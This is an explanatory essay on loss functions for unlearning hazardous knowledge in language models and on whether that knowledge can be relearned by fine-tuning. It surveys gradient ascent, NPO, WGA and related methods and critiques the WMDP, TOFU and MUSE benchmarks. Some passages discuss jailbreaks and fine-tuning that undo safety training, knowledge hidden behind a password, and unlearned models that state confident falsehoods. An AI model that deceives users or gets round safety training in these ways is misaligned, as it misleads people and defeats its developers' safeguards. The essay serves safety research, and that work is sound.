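# Loss functions for unlearning harmful knowledge in language models, and whether the knowledge can be relearned

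## Harmful knowledge, unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers first took it up for privacy and copyright reasons. European law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, publishers object to models that reproduce their books, and retraining a large model from scratch without the disputed text costs too much. Developers also have a safety reason, as they would like a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid, even though it learned relevant facts in training. They can use many loss functions for this. A loss function is a formula that scores the model's current behaviour, and training adjusts the model to lower that score. These loss functions differ in what they train the model to produce instead of the correct answer, and possibly in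 how easily the model can relearn that answer.

### Why refusal is not enough

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and people have found many ways around the refusals. These may include a jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get past the safety training, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is safer in a more basic way, because someone who jailbreaks it still gets nothing useful. For this purpose, a wrong or empty answer is better than a refusal from a model that still contains the right one.

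How much this matters depends on who can access the weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. A company that offers only a chat window can screen prompts and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them privately, without screening. If a company keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning as a service, customers' data can still undo safety training, though Li and colleagues note that the company could run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

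Even perfect unlearning would have limitations. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts it kept, and that much of the hazardous knowledge is also useful to defenders. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, writes that unlearning cannot help when a user pastes the missing information into the prompt.

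### How a model scores an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text so far is "The World Health Organization dates from the year" and the correct next token is "1948". For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token) = e^(logit of that token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

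If only three tokens are possible, with logits of 5 for "1948", 3 for "1949" and 2 for "1945", softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Here the correct token is "1948", so the loss is about 0.17. The loss for an answer of several tokens is the sum of its token losses.

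Lowering the logit of "1948" to 1 reduces its probability to 0.09 and raises the loss to 2.4. Lowering it further raises the loss without limit, because −log p goes to infinity as p approaches zero. But the most likely token changes much earlier. When the logit of "1948" is 2.9, "1949" already ranks first, although "1948" still has a probability of 0.40. The answer margin tracks this change by subtracting the log-probability of the correct token's strongest competitor from that of the correct token. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the margin equals the gap between the two logits. The margin was 2 at the start, and the correct answer loses first place when the margin drops below zero.

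Nearly all the methods in this field minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write in this general form:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss acts on the forget set, which holds the texts or questions whose content the model should no longer reproduce. The retain loss acts on the retain set, where performance should stay the same, and the number λ sets the balance between the two losses. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so training lowers the probability of the forget-set text. Adding cross-entropy on the retain set gives gradient difference, which Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) treat as the baseline in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. Other forget losses train the model towards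 a replacement answer or disturb its internal activations. The retain loss can also penalise drift from the original model's predictions.

The choice of retain set affects what else the model loses during unlearning. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, because retain texts close to the hazardous subjects seemed to teach the unwanted material again. Their model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. This unwanted damage is called disruption, and it makes methods hard to compare, since almost any method can look thorough if λ is small enough. Wang and colleagues address this by blending the weights from before and after unlearning until retained performance is back near its old level, before comparing how much each model has forgotten.

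### What counts as a wrong answer

A model that no longer answers correctly may be refusing, producing near-random text, confidently stating something false, or failing to choose the right option in a multiple-choice test. An unlearning method can produce one of these outcomes without the others. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A model treated with RMU, which pushes internal activations towards a random direction, invented a description of the drug. One treated with NPO, a softened form of gradient ascent, repeated meaningless tokens.

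Refusals are poor evidence of forgetting. Gu and colleagues examined a model trained to say "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. It often declined to answer but still chose the right option in many multiple-choice questions, so the training had masked the knowledge. They therefore asked a follow-up question after each refusal and counted the refusal only if it held up after the follow-up.

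Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. When the same researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, some models that had undergone gradient ascent picked it very often, which looked like an admission of ignorance. But the models kept picking that option after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the effect fell towards chance, which showed that the models had been favouring the option's position.

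Researchers disagree about whether a confident falsehood is a good outcome. Gu and colleagues call it dishonest and consider it more misleading than open uncertainty. Roger sees some promise in mixing false facts with true ones, since an attacker who cannot tell them apart is almost as badly off as one who has no facts. He concedes that innocent users would also get the false facts, and that an attacker might sample many answers and check them against an outside source. The first position focuses on the ordinary user and the second on the attacker, and a developer has to consider both.

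### What the benchmarks measure

Most work on hazardous knowledge relies on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote them to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without including it, for example by asking about a precursor or a component. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit. Guessing scores 25%, and the goal of unlearning is to bring the model's score down to that level. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can reliably avoid the right option only if it still distinguishes that option from the others.

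To check the proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public set as a proxy, at least for the method they tried.

A harder problem is that a model only has to recognize the correct option, whereas a person seeking help needs it to recall the answer without being given options. The options also contain clues to the answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions. One small model, Gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, and for 39 of those it did so without seeing the question. To address the wider problem, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used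 another language model to separate the biosecurity questions that make sense without their options from those that do not.

The scoring method can even reverse a conclusion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports an attack on an unlearned model that added an optimised string of tokens to the prompt. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 53.9% when scored by the most probable answer letter, which suggests that the knowledge had survived, but only 26.3% when scored by what the model actually wrote. Fan and colleagues also find errors in the opposite direction, where multiple-choice scores overstate the success of unlearning and hide damage to the model's free-form answers. It seems unwise to accept a claim of either forgetting or recovery on letter scores alone.

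WMDP also comes with texts for the forget set, but they match the questions only loosely. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of these texts for at least one of the longer keywords from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore erase the knowledge in the cybersecurity texts and leave the model still able to answer many of the cybersecurity questions.

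*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests unlearning on invented facts, which makes the test less realistic but easier to control. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) generated 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers each, fine-tuned a model on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the facts exist nowhere else, the researchers can train a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors and compare the unlearned model with it. Their main measure, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one, with a correction for length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the true answer.

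TOFU's main weakness is that models learn its facts through fine-tuning, late and in a narrow batch, whereas they learn hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found signs that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning holds. Fan and colleagues observed that the preliminary fine-tuning harms the model's general ability, which makes any later damage harder to measure. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) points out that TOFU also reuses its training questions in evaluation. TOFU also tests forgotten and retained authors separately. *Position* (2024), a critique of such benchmarks, combined one question of each kind in a single query, and many methods that had scored well then struggled.

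MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) addresses the concerns of copyright holders. Using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model still continues a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data. The other three criteria cover general usefulness, large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. The detection score is less reliable, since *EvoMU* (2026) warns that it can vary a lot with the sample of texts used. MUSE also adds its texts to the model by fine-tuning and contains nothing hazardous, so WMDP is more relevant to dangerous knowledge, despite its faults.

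### Suppression, removal and relearning

Suppression makes knowledge hard to elicit, whether or not the weights still store it, while removal changes the weights so that they no longer carry the information. Deeb and Roger define removal precisely, using the example of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and a model had learned that instead. After complete removal, it should be impossible to tell from the weights whether the model had learned 1948 or 1949. Formally, removal means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

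Researchers disagree about whether developers need to remove harmful knowledge from a model or only suppress it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge if the model behaves properly under the expected conditions of use. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, hold that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten, and that no method they reviewed reliably achieves this. The disagreement is largely about access to the model. Suppression is a reasonable aim against casual users of a monitored service, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who has the weights.

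Examining a model's activations does not settle whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and recovered little from their unlearned models. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also fail on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract answers from them. Researchers therefore use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the knowledge comes back. What the result shows depends on the fine-tuning data.

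In one relearning test, researchers retrain the model on material from the forget set and count the steps or examples needed to restore its accuracy. This measures how much training someone who already has the material would need to restore the knowledge. It gives little evidence about whether the knowledge was removed, because a model that never knew the facts would learn them too, and Deeb and Roger note that there is no reliable baseline for judging when relearning is too fast. A method that only slows fine-tuning would also score well.

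Deeb and Roger test whether retraining a model on some unlearned facts brings back others from the same category. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain on 628 of them and test on the other 157. Since the retraining facts don't help the model guess the test facts, any large gain on the test facts must come from information still in the weights. They divide the resulting accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining, so that practice with the question format does not count as recovery. By this measure, at least 88% of the accuracy on facts learned in pretraining came back.

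One reader of Roger's essay objected that the test may be too strict, because even perfect removal might leave a gap in the model's knowledge that a little related data would quickly fill. The reply was that a gap so easy to fill would not give much protection either. However, a low score proves less than a high one. If a model released the information only in response to a password, and that restriction also withstood fine-tuning, the test would not detect the information still in the weights.

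Some relearning tests fine-tune the model on harmless text from the same field that omits the answers. Ren and colleagues describe earlier work in which small amounts of such text restored supposedly forgotten information. If the text really does omit the answers, recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. It also means that a customer could undo the unlearning by accident. Failure to recover anything is only weak evidence of removal, because a better choice of data might have worked. Fan and colleagues fine-tune on unrelated tasks instead. The methods that best withstand this are not the ones that best withstand retraining on part of the forget set, so a developer has to test for each separately.

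## The case for a bounded penalty on the correct answer

Most of the forget losses that act directly on the correct answer began as fixes for gradient ascent, which minimises log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. A developer can run gradient ascent with only the forget set, but it tends to ruin the model. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a model trained this way to forget some of TOFU's invented authors answered a question about the first US president by repeating the fragment "narr".

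Supporters of a bounded penalty attribute this damage to losses that have no finite minimum. If the loss has one, and its gradient for a token shrinks as that token becomes unlikely, training should do little further harm once it has suppressed the answer. There is good evidence that such losses damage the model less, but it is less clear whether they suppress the knowledge itself or only one wording of it.

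### Gradient ascent has no end point

A forget loss works by changing the correct token's logit, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit determines how strongly. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) derive this for gradient ascent in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. Each step lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability.

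In the World Health Organization example, "1948" starts with a probability of 0.84, so the push is only 0.16. The push rises to 0.9 when the probability has fallen to 0.1, and to 0.999 when it has fallen to 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes weakly while the answer is likely and hardest when its probability is already close to zero. Since log p has no lowest value, the loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

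Adding a retain loss helps, but not enough. The original model already predicts the retain set well, so the retain loss starts with small gradients, while the forget loss's gradients stay near full strength. Zhang and colleagues measured the result on TOFU using forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. They count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth training step and then declined sharply, with or without a retain loss. When forgetting 5% or 10%, it never reached 0.05.

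Stopping training early is an option, but it is hard to time. Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case without a discernible pattern. Outside TOFU, developers usually have no reference model for checking whether they have reached it.

### Penalties that fade

The most direct repair is to minimise p, the probability of the correct answer, instead of log p. This loss is bounded because p cannot fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). Another candidate is the unlikelihood loss from text generation research, −log(1 − p), which is very large when the model is nearly certain of the answer and falls to zero as p does. Its gradient with respect to the logit is p.

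Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, propose confidence-weighted gradient ascent, or WGA. It multiplies each token's term by a power of that token's probability:

loss = sum over tokens of p^α × log p

With α = 0, WGA is plain gradient ascent, and a larger α makes the update shrink sooner as p falls. If training treats the weight p^α as a constant when computing the gradient, WGA with α = 1 is the same as minimising p. This is because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and multiplying by the weight p cancels the division. More generally, treating the weight as a constant gives WGA the same gradient as the bounded loss p^α/α for any α > 0.

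Holding the weight fixed is essential. If training also differentiated the weight, the loss for α = 1 would be p log p, which has its minimum at p = 0.37. Training would then raise the probability of any correct token below 0.37.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses the original model to decide when to ease off. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and treated each forget-set answer as a rejected one, which gives

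loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability of the whole answer, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). The weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as p falls far below p₀, with β controlling how fast it shrinks. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

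SimNPO is a simplified version which, as Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, note, removes the reference model. It also corrects for the answer's length. Its loss is

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log p − γ)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and γ is an optional offset. With γ = 0 this simplifies to (2/β) × log(1 + p^(β/n)), so the loss depends on the average probability per token.

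The table below gives the push on the correct token's logit for a one-token answer. The NPO row assumes β = 1 and an original probability of 0.9, and the SimNPO row assumes β = 1 and γ = 0.

| Forget loss | Push on the logit | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, log p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
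| p, or WGA with α = 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| WGA with α = 5 | p⁵(1 − p) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | about 0 |
| NPO | 2p(1 − p)/(p + 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO | 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p) | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

All the repairs weaken at low probability, as intended, but they differ more at high probability. Only −log(1 − p) pushes hard on an answer when the model is certain of it. The others start about as slowly as gradient ascent, which matters because a well-memorised fact may have a probability of 0.99 or more.

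Suppose that training moves only the correct token's logit, by a tenth of the loss's gradient at each step. Gradient ascent and −log(1 − p) each take about 130 steps to bring p from 0.9 down to 0.1, while minimising p takes about 270. Gradient ascent then takes only about 50 more steps to reach 0.001, but the other two each take about 10,000 because their gradients shrink as p approaches zero. These two losses therefore effectively stop lowering p soon after the answer has become unlikely. Critics suspect that this also leaves the knowledge easy to relearn, but it does limit the damage.

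These figures don't carry over directly to real training, because most of the experiments on TOFU use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels much of the effect when all the gradients shrink together. Their relative sizes still matter, because tokens with larger gradients have more influence on the update. Under gradient ascent, a token with probability 0.001 has ten times the gradient of a token with probability 0.9. Under −log(1 − p), the more probable token has the larger gradient, by a factor of 900.

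NPO is also weak on long answers because its weight depends on the whole answer's probability. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and unlearning has lowered each token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8. The whole answer is now about a tenth as likely as before, and with β = 1 the weight has dropped to 0.17. But each token is still the most likely one at its position, so a model that always picks the most likely token would reproduce the answer word for word. A smaller β reduces the problem, with β = 0.5 giving a weight of 0.47. SimNPO, which averages over the tokens, would give a weight of 0.89 before its constant division by the answer's length. Wang and colleagues instead apply NPO's weight to each token separately.

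### Does the gradient explode or merely persist?

Two explanations of why gradient ascent collapses seem at first to conflict. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a factor of 1/p. The gradient of log p with respect to the model's weights is 1/p times the gradient of p, and 1/p grows without limit as p falls. In their experiment, 1/p passed 10^17 at around the thirtieth step, which suggests an exploding gradient.

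But the gradient of p shrinks at the same time. With respect to the logit, it is p(1 − p), and multiplying this by 1/p gives 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a gradient that stays constant in size instead of diminishing. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that the gradient at the logits stays above a fixed positive size as gradient ascent drives the loss up.

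The accounts are compatible if 1/p describes a token's relative weight. Gradient ascent gives a token with probability 0.001 a thousand times as much influence as minimising p would, and a token with probability 0.5 only twice as much. Training therefore concentrates on tokens it has already suppressed, at the expense of everything else the model does. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves, and it holds even if no gradient is large.

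The researchers' own settings support this reading. In their benchmark runs, they clipped the gradient, scaling it down whenever its overall size exceeded 1. Gradient ascent still reduced the model's general usefulness to zero when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of TOFU, so oversized gradients can hardly be the main cause.

Gradients inside the network can still become very large later in training. Garg and colleagues argue that the logits grow without limit because the push on them never fades. Either the last layer's weights must then also grow without limit, or the gradient on those weights must become arbitrarily large at some steps. This growth can spread back to earlier layers. When they combined gradient ascent with a retain loss on a small model, Phi-1.5, they measured gradients of around 10^5 within 1,000 iterations.

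Zhang and colleagues prove how much a shrinking gradient slows divergence, though only for logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model. They assume that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the inputs hardly overlap. Under gradient ascent, the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. NPO still diverges, because its loss approaches its finite lower bound only as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, and no finite logits give a probability of exactly zero.

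The experiments agree with the logistic regression result, although language models are not logistic regressions. In a synthetic classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, a model trained with gradient ascent drifted steadily away from a retrained model on the examples to keep, even with a retain loss. A model trained with NPO and a retain loss drifted slowly and then settled.

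Zhang and colleagues tested methods on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss both passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. The researchers scored each method at the epoch of its best forget quality. If anything, this helps the unstable methods, so NPO's advantage is probably real. With a larger weight on the retain loss, NPO also passed when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

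The paper reports that, unexpectedly, the retain loss improved forgetting as well as usefulness, up to a point. It suggests that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular fact. The model then writes a fluent sentence with a wrong name or occupation, as would a model that had never seen the author in question.

### Measuring the damage step by step

End-of-training scores do not show when the damage happens. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced the gradient effect, which is the dot product, at each training step, of the gradient of the forget loss and the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy on some set of test data. If it is negative, a training step on the forget loss will make the model worse at predicting those data. A developer would like a strongly negative value on the forget set and zero or above on everything else.

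They computed this for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as it unlearned 5% of TOFU in about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set fell from around zero to −350,000. The effect on the other data followed almost exactly, and at times the damage exceeded the forgetting. Most of the fall happened between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the forgetting could exceed the damage, which fits the finding that gradient ascent works for a short while. The damage was greatest in the layers nearest the input, apart from the first, which turns tokens into vectors.

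WGA affected the forget set much more than other data, even with α as low as 0.1. Wang and colleagues explain this as a form of early stopping that acts on each token separately. NPO also did less damage than gradient ascent, though it produced weaker forgetting.

NPO seems to do more than stop early. When the researchers grouped forget-set examples by their NPO weight, unlearning the heavily weighted ones tended to do little harm to performance on other data. But these examples also contributed less to forgetting, and the weighting was imperfect, since unlearning some examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did a lot of harm. When the researchers applied the weights token by token, the harm came close to zero while forgetting remained strong.

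These measurements use a dot product, which grows with the size of the gradients, so a loss with smaller gradients will show less damage almost automatically. The ratio of forgetting to damage within one method is therefore more informative than comparing raw sizes between methods. The gradient effect also describes only a small step from the current weights. Even so, all of the forget losses had a negative effect on the other data overall, which is a good reason to keep a retain loss whichever penalty is used.

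The benchmark results are consistent with the step-by-step account. Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs little help to reproduce an original answer in full. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after it unlearned 10% of TOFU. Every method also used a retain loss that penalised drift from the original model's predictions.

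| Method | Extraction strength on the forget set (lower is better) | Extraction strength on retained data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| NPO applied token by token | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 |

WGA removed nearly as much of the target knowledge as gradient ascent and preserved most of the model's other knowledge. It used α = 7 here, which concentrates the updates on tokens with a probability near 0.9 and almost ignores those below 0.5. Updates that fade this early may have been enough partly because the model in TOFU has only just memorised the answers and is very sure of them. WGA might not work as well on knowledge that a model holds less confidently.

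On forget quality, however, NPO did better than WGA in the same runs, with a p-value of about 0.000005 compared with roughly 0.00000000002. Neither came close to resembling a model that had never seen the authors. The NPO result conflicts with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose NPO runs passed the threshold at 10%. They trained for ten epochs instead of five, used a different retain loss and reported the best epoch, any of which might explain the gap.

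A model scores well on extraction strength by erasing as much as possible, and on forget quality by imitating a model that never learned the material. That imitation may matter for a privacy request, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge will mostly care that the answers are gone and the rest of the model still works. WGA's result therefore seems more relevant for hazardous knowledge.

### Penalties on the runner-up and on the raw logit

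A loss on p alone does not control which token takes over. Cha and colleagues think that gradient ascent wastes effort here, because it raises the logits of all the other tokens in a large vocabulary. Their inverted hinge loss concentrates on the strongest competitor:

loss = 1 + p − p*

where p* is the probability of the most likely token other than the correct one. The loss lies between 0 and 2, and it is lowest when the model is certain of the competitor. The push on the correct token's logit is p(1 − p + p*), which is always between one and two times the push from minimising p. It therefore fades in the same way.

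When "1948" has probability 0.844, "1949" 0.114 and "1945" 0.042, the inverted hinge pushes "1948" down by 0.23, "1949" up by 0.20 and "1945" up by 0.03. Gradient ascent pushes them in the same directions by 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so a somewhat larger share of its upward push goes to "1945". Once "1949" has overtaken "1948", the inverted hinge pushes "1945" down as well. For remaining tokens such as "1945", the derivative is p(v) × (p* − p), where p(v) is the token's own probability. The main text of the paper prints this with an extra −1, but the derivation in its appendix is correct.

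To test the loss, Cha and colleagues made GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each, known to be easy to extract. They counted a set of passages as forgotten when the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. They then measured perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. For the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 578 after gradient ascent alone and to 54 after gradient ascent with a retain loss. With the inverted hinge and the same retain loss, it rose only to 18.1.

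The inverted hinge's advantage over gradient ascent was less consistent in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, gradient ascent with a retain loss gave a perplexity of 10.8 and the inverted hinge 11.0, both slightly better than the original model's 11.5. At 2.7 billion, the inverted hinge was again better, with 10.7 against 17.9 for gradient ascent.

The inverted hinge is also slow when researchers train only adapters, as many do. Adapters are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. With them, the inverted hinge needed more epochs, and in several cases it failed to forget the passages within the limit of 20. Cha and colleagues largely solved this by choosing the adapters' starting values from the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. In a comparison by Garg and colleagues on TOFU, the inverted hinge had a forget quality of around 10^−17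 after unlearning 10% of the authors, almost the same as before unlearning. General usefulness hardly changed either, possibly because the loss changed the model so little.

Some researchers have left probabilities out of the loss altogether. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, point out that a model can raise its cross-entropy on the correct token in two ways. It can lower that token's logit, or it can raise the logit of a token that already dominates. In the latter case the model drowns out the knowledge and may not erase any of it. Their selective logit loss is meant to prevent this:

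loss = logit of the correct token − average of all logits

Their text describes subtracting the average logit, but their printed equation subtracts the sum. They must mean the average, because the subtraction is meant to keep training from reducing the loss by lowering every logit by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average prevents this, since a equal shift in every logit then leaves the loss unchanged. If the sum were subtracted instead, training could reduce the loss forever by raising every logit by the same amount. The correct token's logit would also cancel out of the loss, because the sum includes it.

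The selective logit loss's push on the correct logit stays at almost exactly 1 at every probability, so, like gradient ascent, the loss has no end point. A developer could add one by switching the loss off when the answer margin reaches a chosen negative value. Sondej and colleagues list the version without this cutoff among their failed methods. It sometimes beat cross-entropy but was "not very reliable across datasets". When they tried to unlearn a tendency to cruelty instead of knowledge, going back to ordinary cross-entropy had the biggest effect.

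### Keeping gradient ascent and limiting something else

Another option is to leave the loss unbounded and limit how much the model's weights can change. Garg and colleagues do this by modifying adapters, which ordinarily add the product of two small matrices, ABᵀ, to a layer's weights with no limit on its size. They apply a bounded function to every entry of the product, either tanh(ABᵀ) or sin(ωABᵀ), where ω is a fixed frequency. Each weight can then change by at most 1, however long gradient ascent continues. The method works only with adapters, because applying a bounded function to the original weights would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

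The reported results are strong. On Phi-1.5, after unlearning 10% of TOFU, the sine version reached a forget quality of 0.94 with no loss of general usefulness. Gradient ascent with a retain loss and ordinary adapters scored about 10^−15 and lost nearly half of the model's usefulness. The sine version's gradients stayed between 10 and 100, while those of the ordinary adapters reached 10^5.

Garg and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline. But their results include a better baseline, which maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set and scored 0.79 with the same usefulness. The improvement over that method is small. Bounding the weights seems to make gradient ascent work, but these results don't show that it clearly beats choosing a better loss.

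On MUSE's news articles, the sine version scored 5.2 for knowledge of the forget set, while a model that never saw those articles scored 33.1. The sine version's score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to 42.1. Bounded weights therefore prevent runaway growth but don't stop the model from forgetting too much.

Smoothed gradient ascent relies on a counterweight. For each example in the forget set, Pang and colleagues find or generate several harmless ones, such as similar questions from the retain set or safe text by another model. Training then raises the loss on the forget example while lowering it on the harmless ones. With K examples in each group and a smoothing rate r, their formula is

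loss = (1 − r + r/K) × forget loss + (r/K) × sum of losses on harmless examples

in which the forget loss is that of gradient ascent, and r = 0 gives gradient ascent alone. The sign of r is confusing. In this formula a positive r makes the model learn the harmless examples, but in the label vector from which Pang and colleagues start, a positive r makes it unlearn them. Most of their best results use a negative r. That fits their description of the method only if the label vector is right.

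Whichever sign is meant, the forget loss still has no minimum, and this damaged the models in the experiments. Gradient ascent on passages from Harry Potter raised the perplexity of the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT from 16 to about 10^71. The best smoothed version reported for that model still had a perplexity of 670,000, which made it useless, yet it scored almost perfectly on the test of forgetting. Results were better for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where one setting reduced perplexity from 47 to 11.5, compared with the original model's 9.0.

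On MUSE's news articles, retained knowledge rose from 0 under gradient ascent to 1.9, compared with 55.2 for the original model. On TOFU's smallest task, forget quality for OPT improved from 0.05 to 0.40, but for Llama 2 it did not improve until the researchers switched to harmless examples written by GPT-4o mini. Good neighbouring text evidently helps. It looks unreliable as a substitute for a bounded loss, but a developer could combine the two.

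### Probability that moves to a paraphrase

The best objection to this family of losses is that they penalise a particular string of tokens, while the same fact can be stated in many ways. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. They used NPO to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU, then asked it what language one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in. The original answer was a full sentence ending in "English to reach a global audience". The unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

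The usual scores suggested that the model had forgotten something, even though it gave the correct answer. The measured probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, its overlap in wording with the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and an inverted version of the truth ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Gradient ascent scored close to zero on the same measures because its model had collapsed into repeating the word "always".

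This happens because softmax probabilities add up to one. Whatever probability the original answer loses must go to other answers, and it tends to go to those that were already likely, which often have the same meaning. The derivatives for gradient ascent show the same for single tokens, since each alternative rises in proportion to its own probability. When the correct token is "1948", the most likely alternative may well be a wrong year. But when the correct token is the first word of a sentence, such as the author's name, the most likely alternative may be "She", and the sentence can then go on to state the same fact.

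A bounded loss does not prevent this and may make it harder to notice. NPO stops lowering the probability of the original sentence once that sentence is unlikely, even if "English" is still a likely answer. The inverted hinge is also designed to raise the probability of the most likely alternative.

The example covers only one question and one small model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The problem also depends on the forget set. A short answer with a single natural wording, such as a year, leaves less room for paraphrase than a long sentence does, and a forget set with several wordings of each fact should also leave less room.

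Li and colleagues respond by extending the penalty to whatever the model would otherwise say. One version of their method adds the model's most probable tokens to the target of the forget loss, so that training suppresses them along with the correct token. Another samples complete answers in which the model is confident and adds them to the forget set. They report that both versions forget more thoroughly than earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP while preserving the rest of the model about as well or better.

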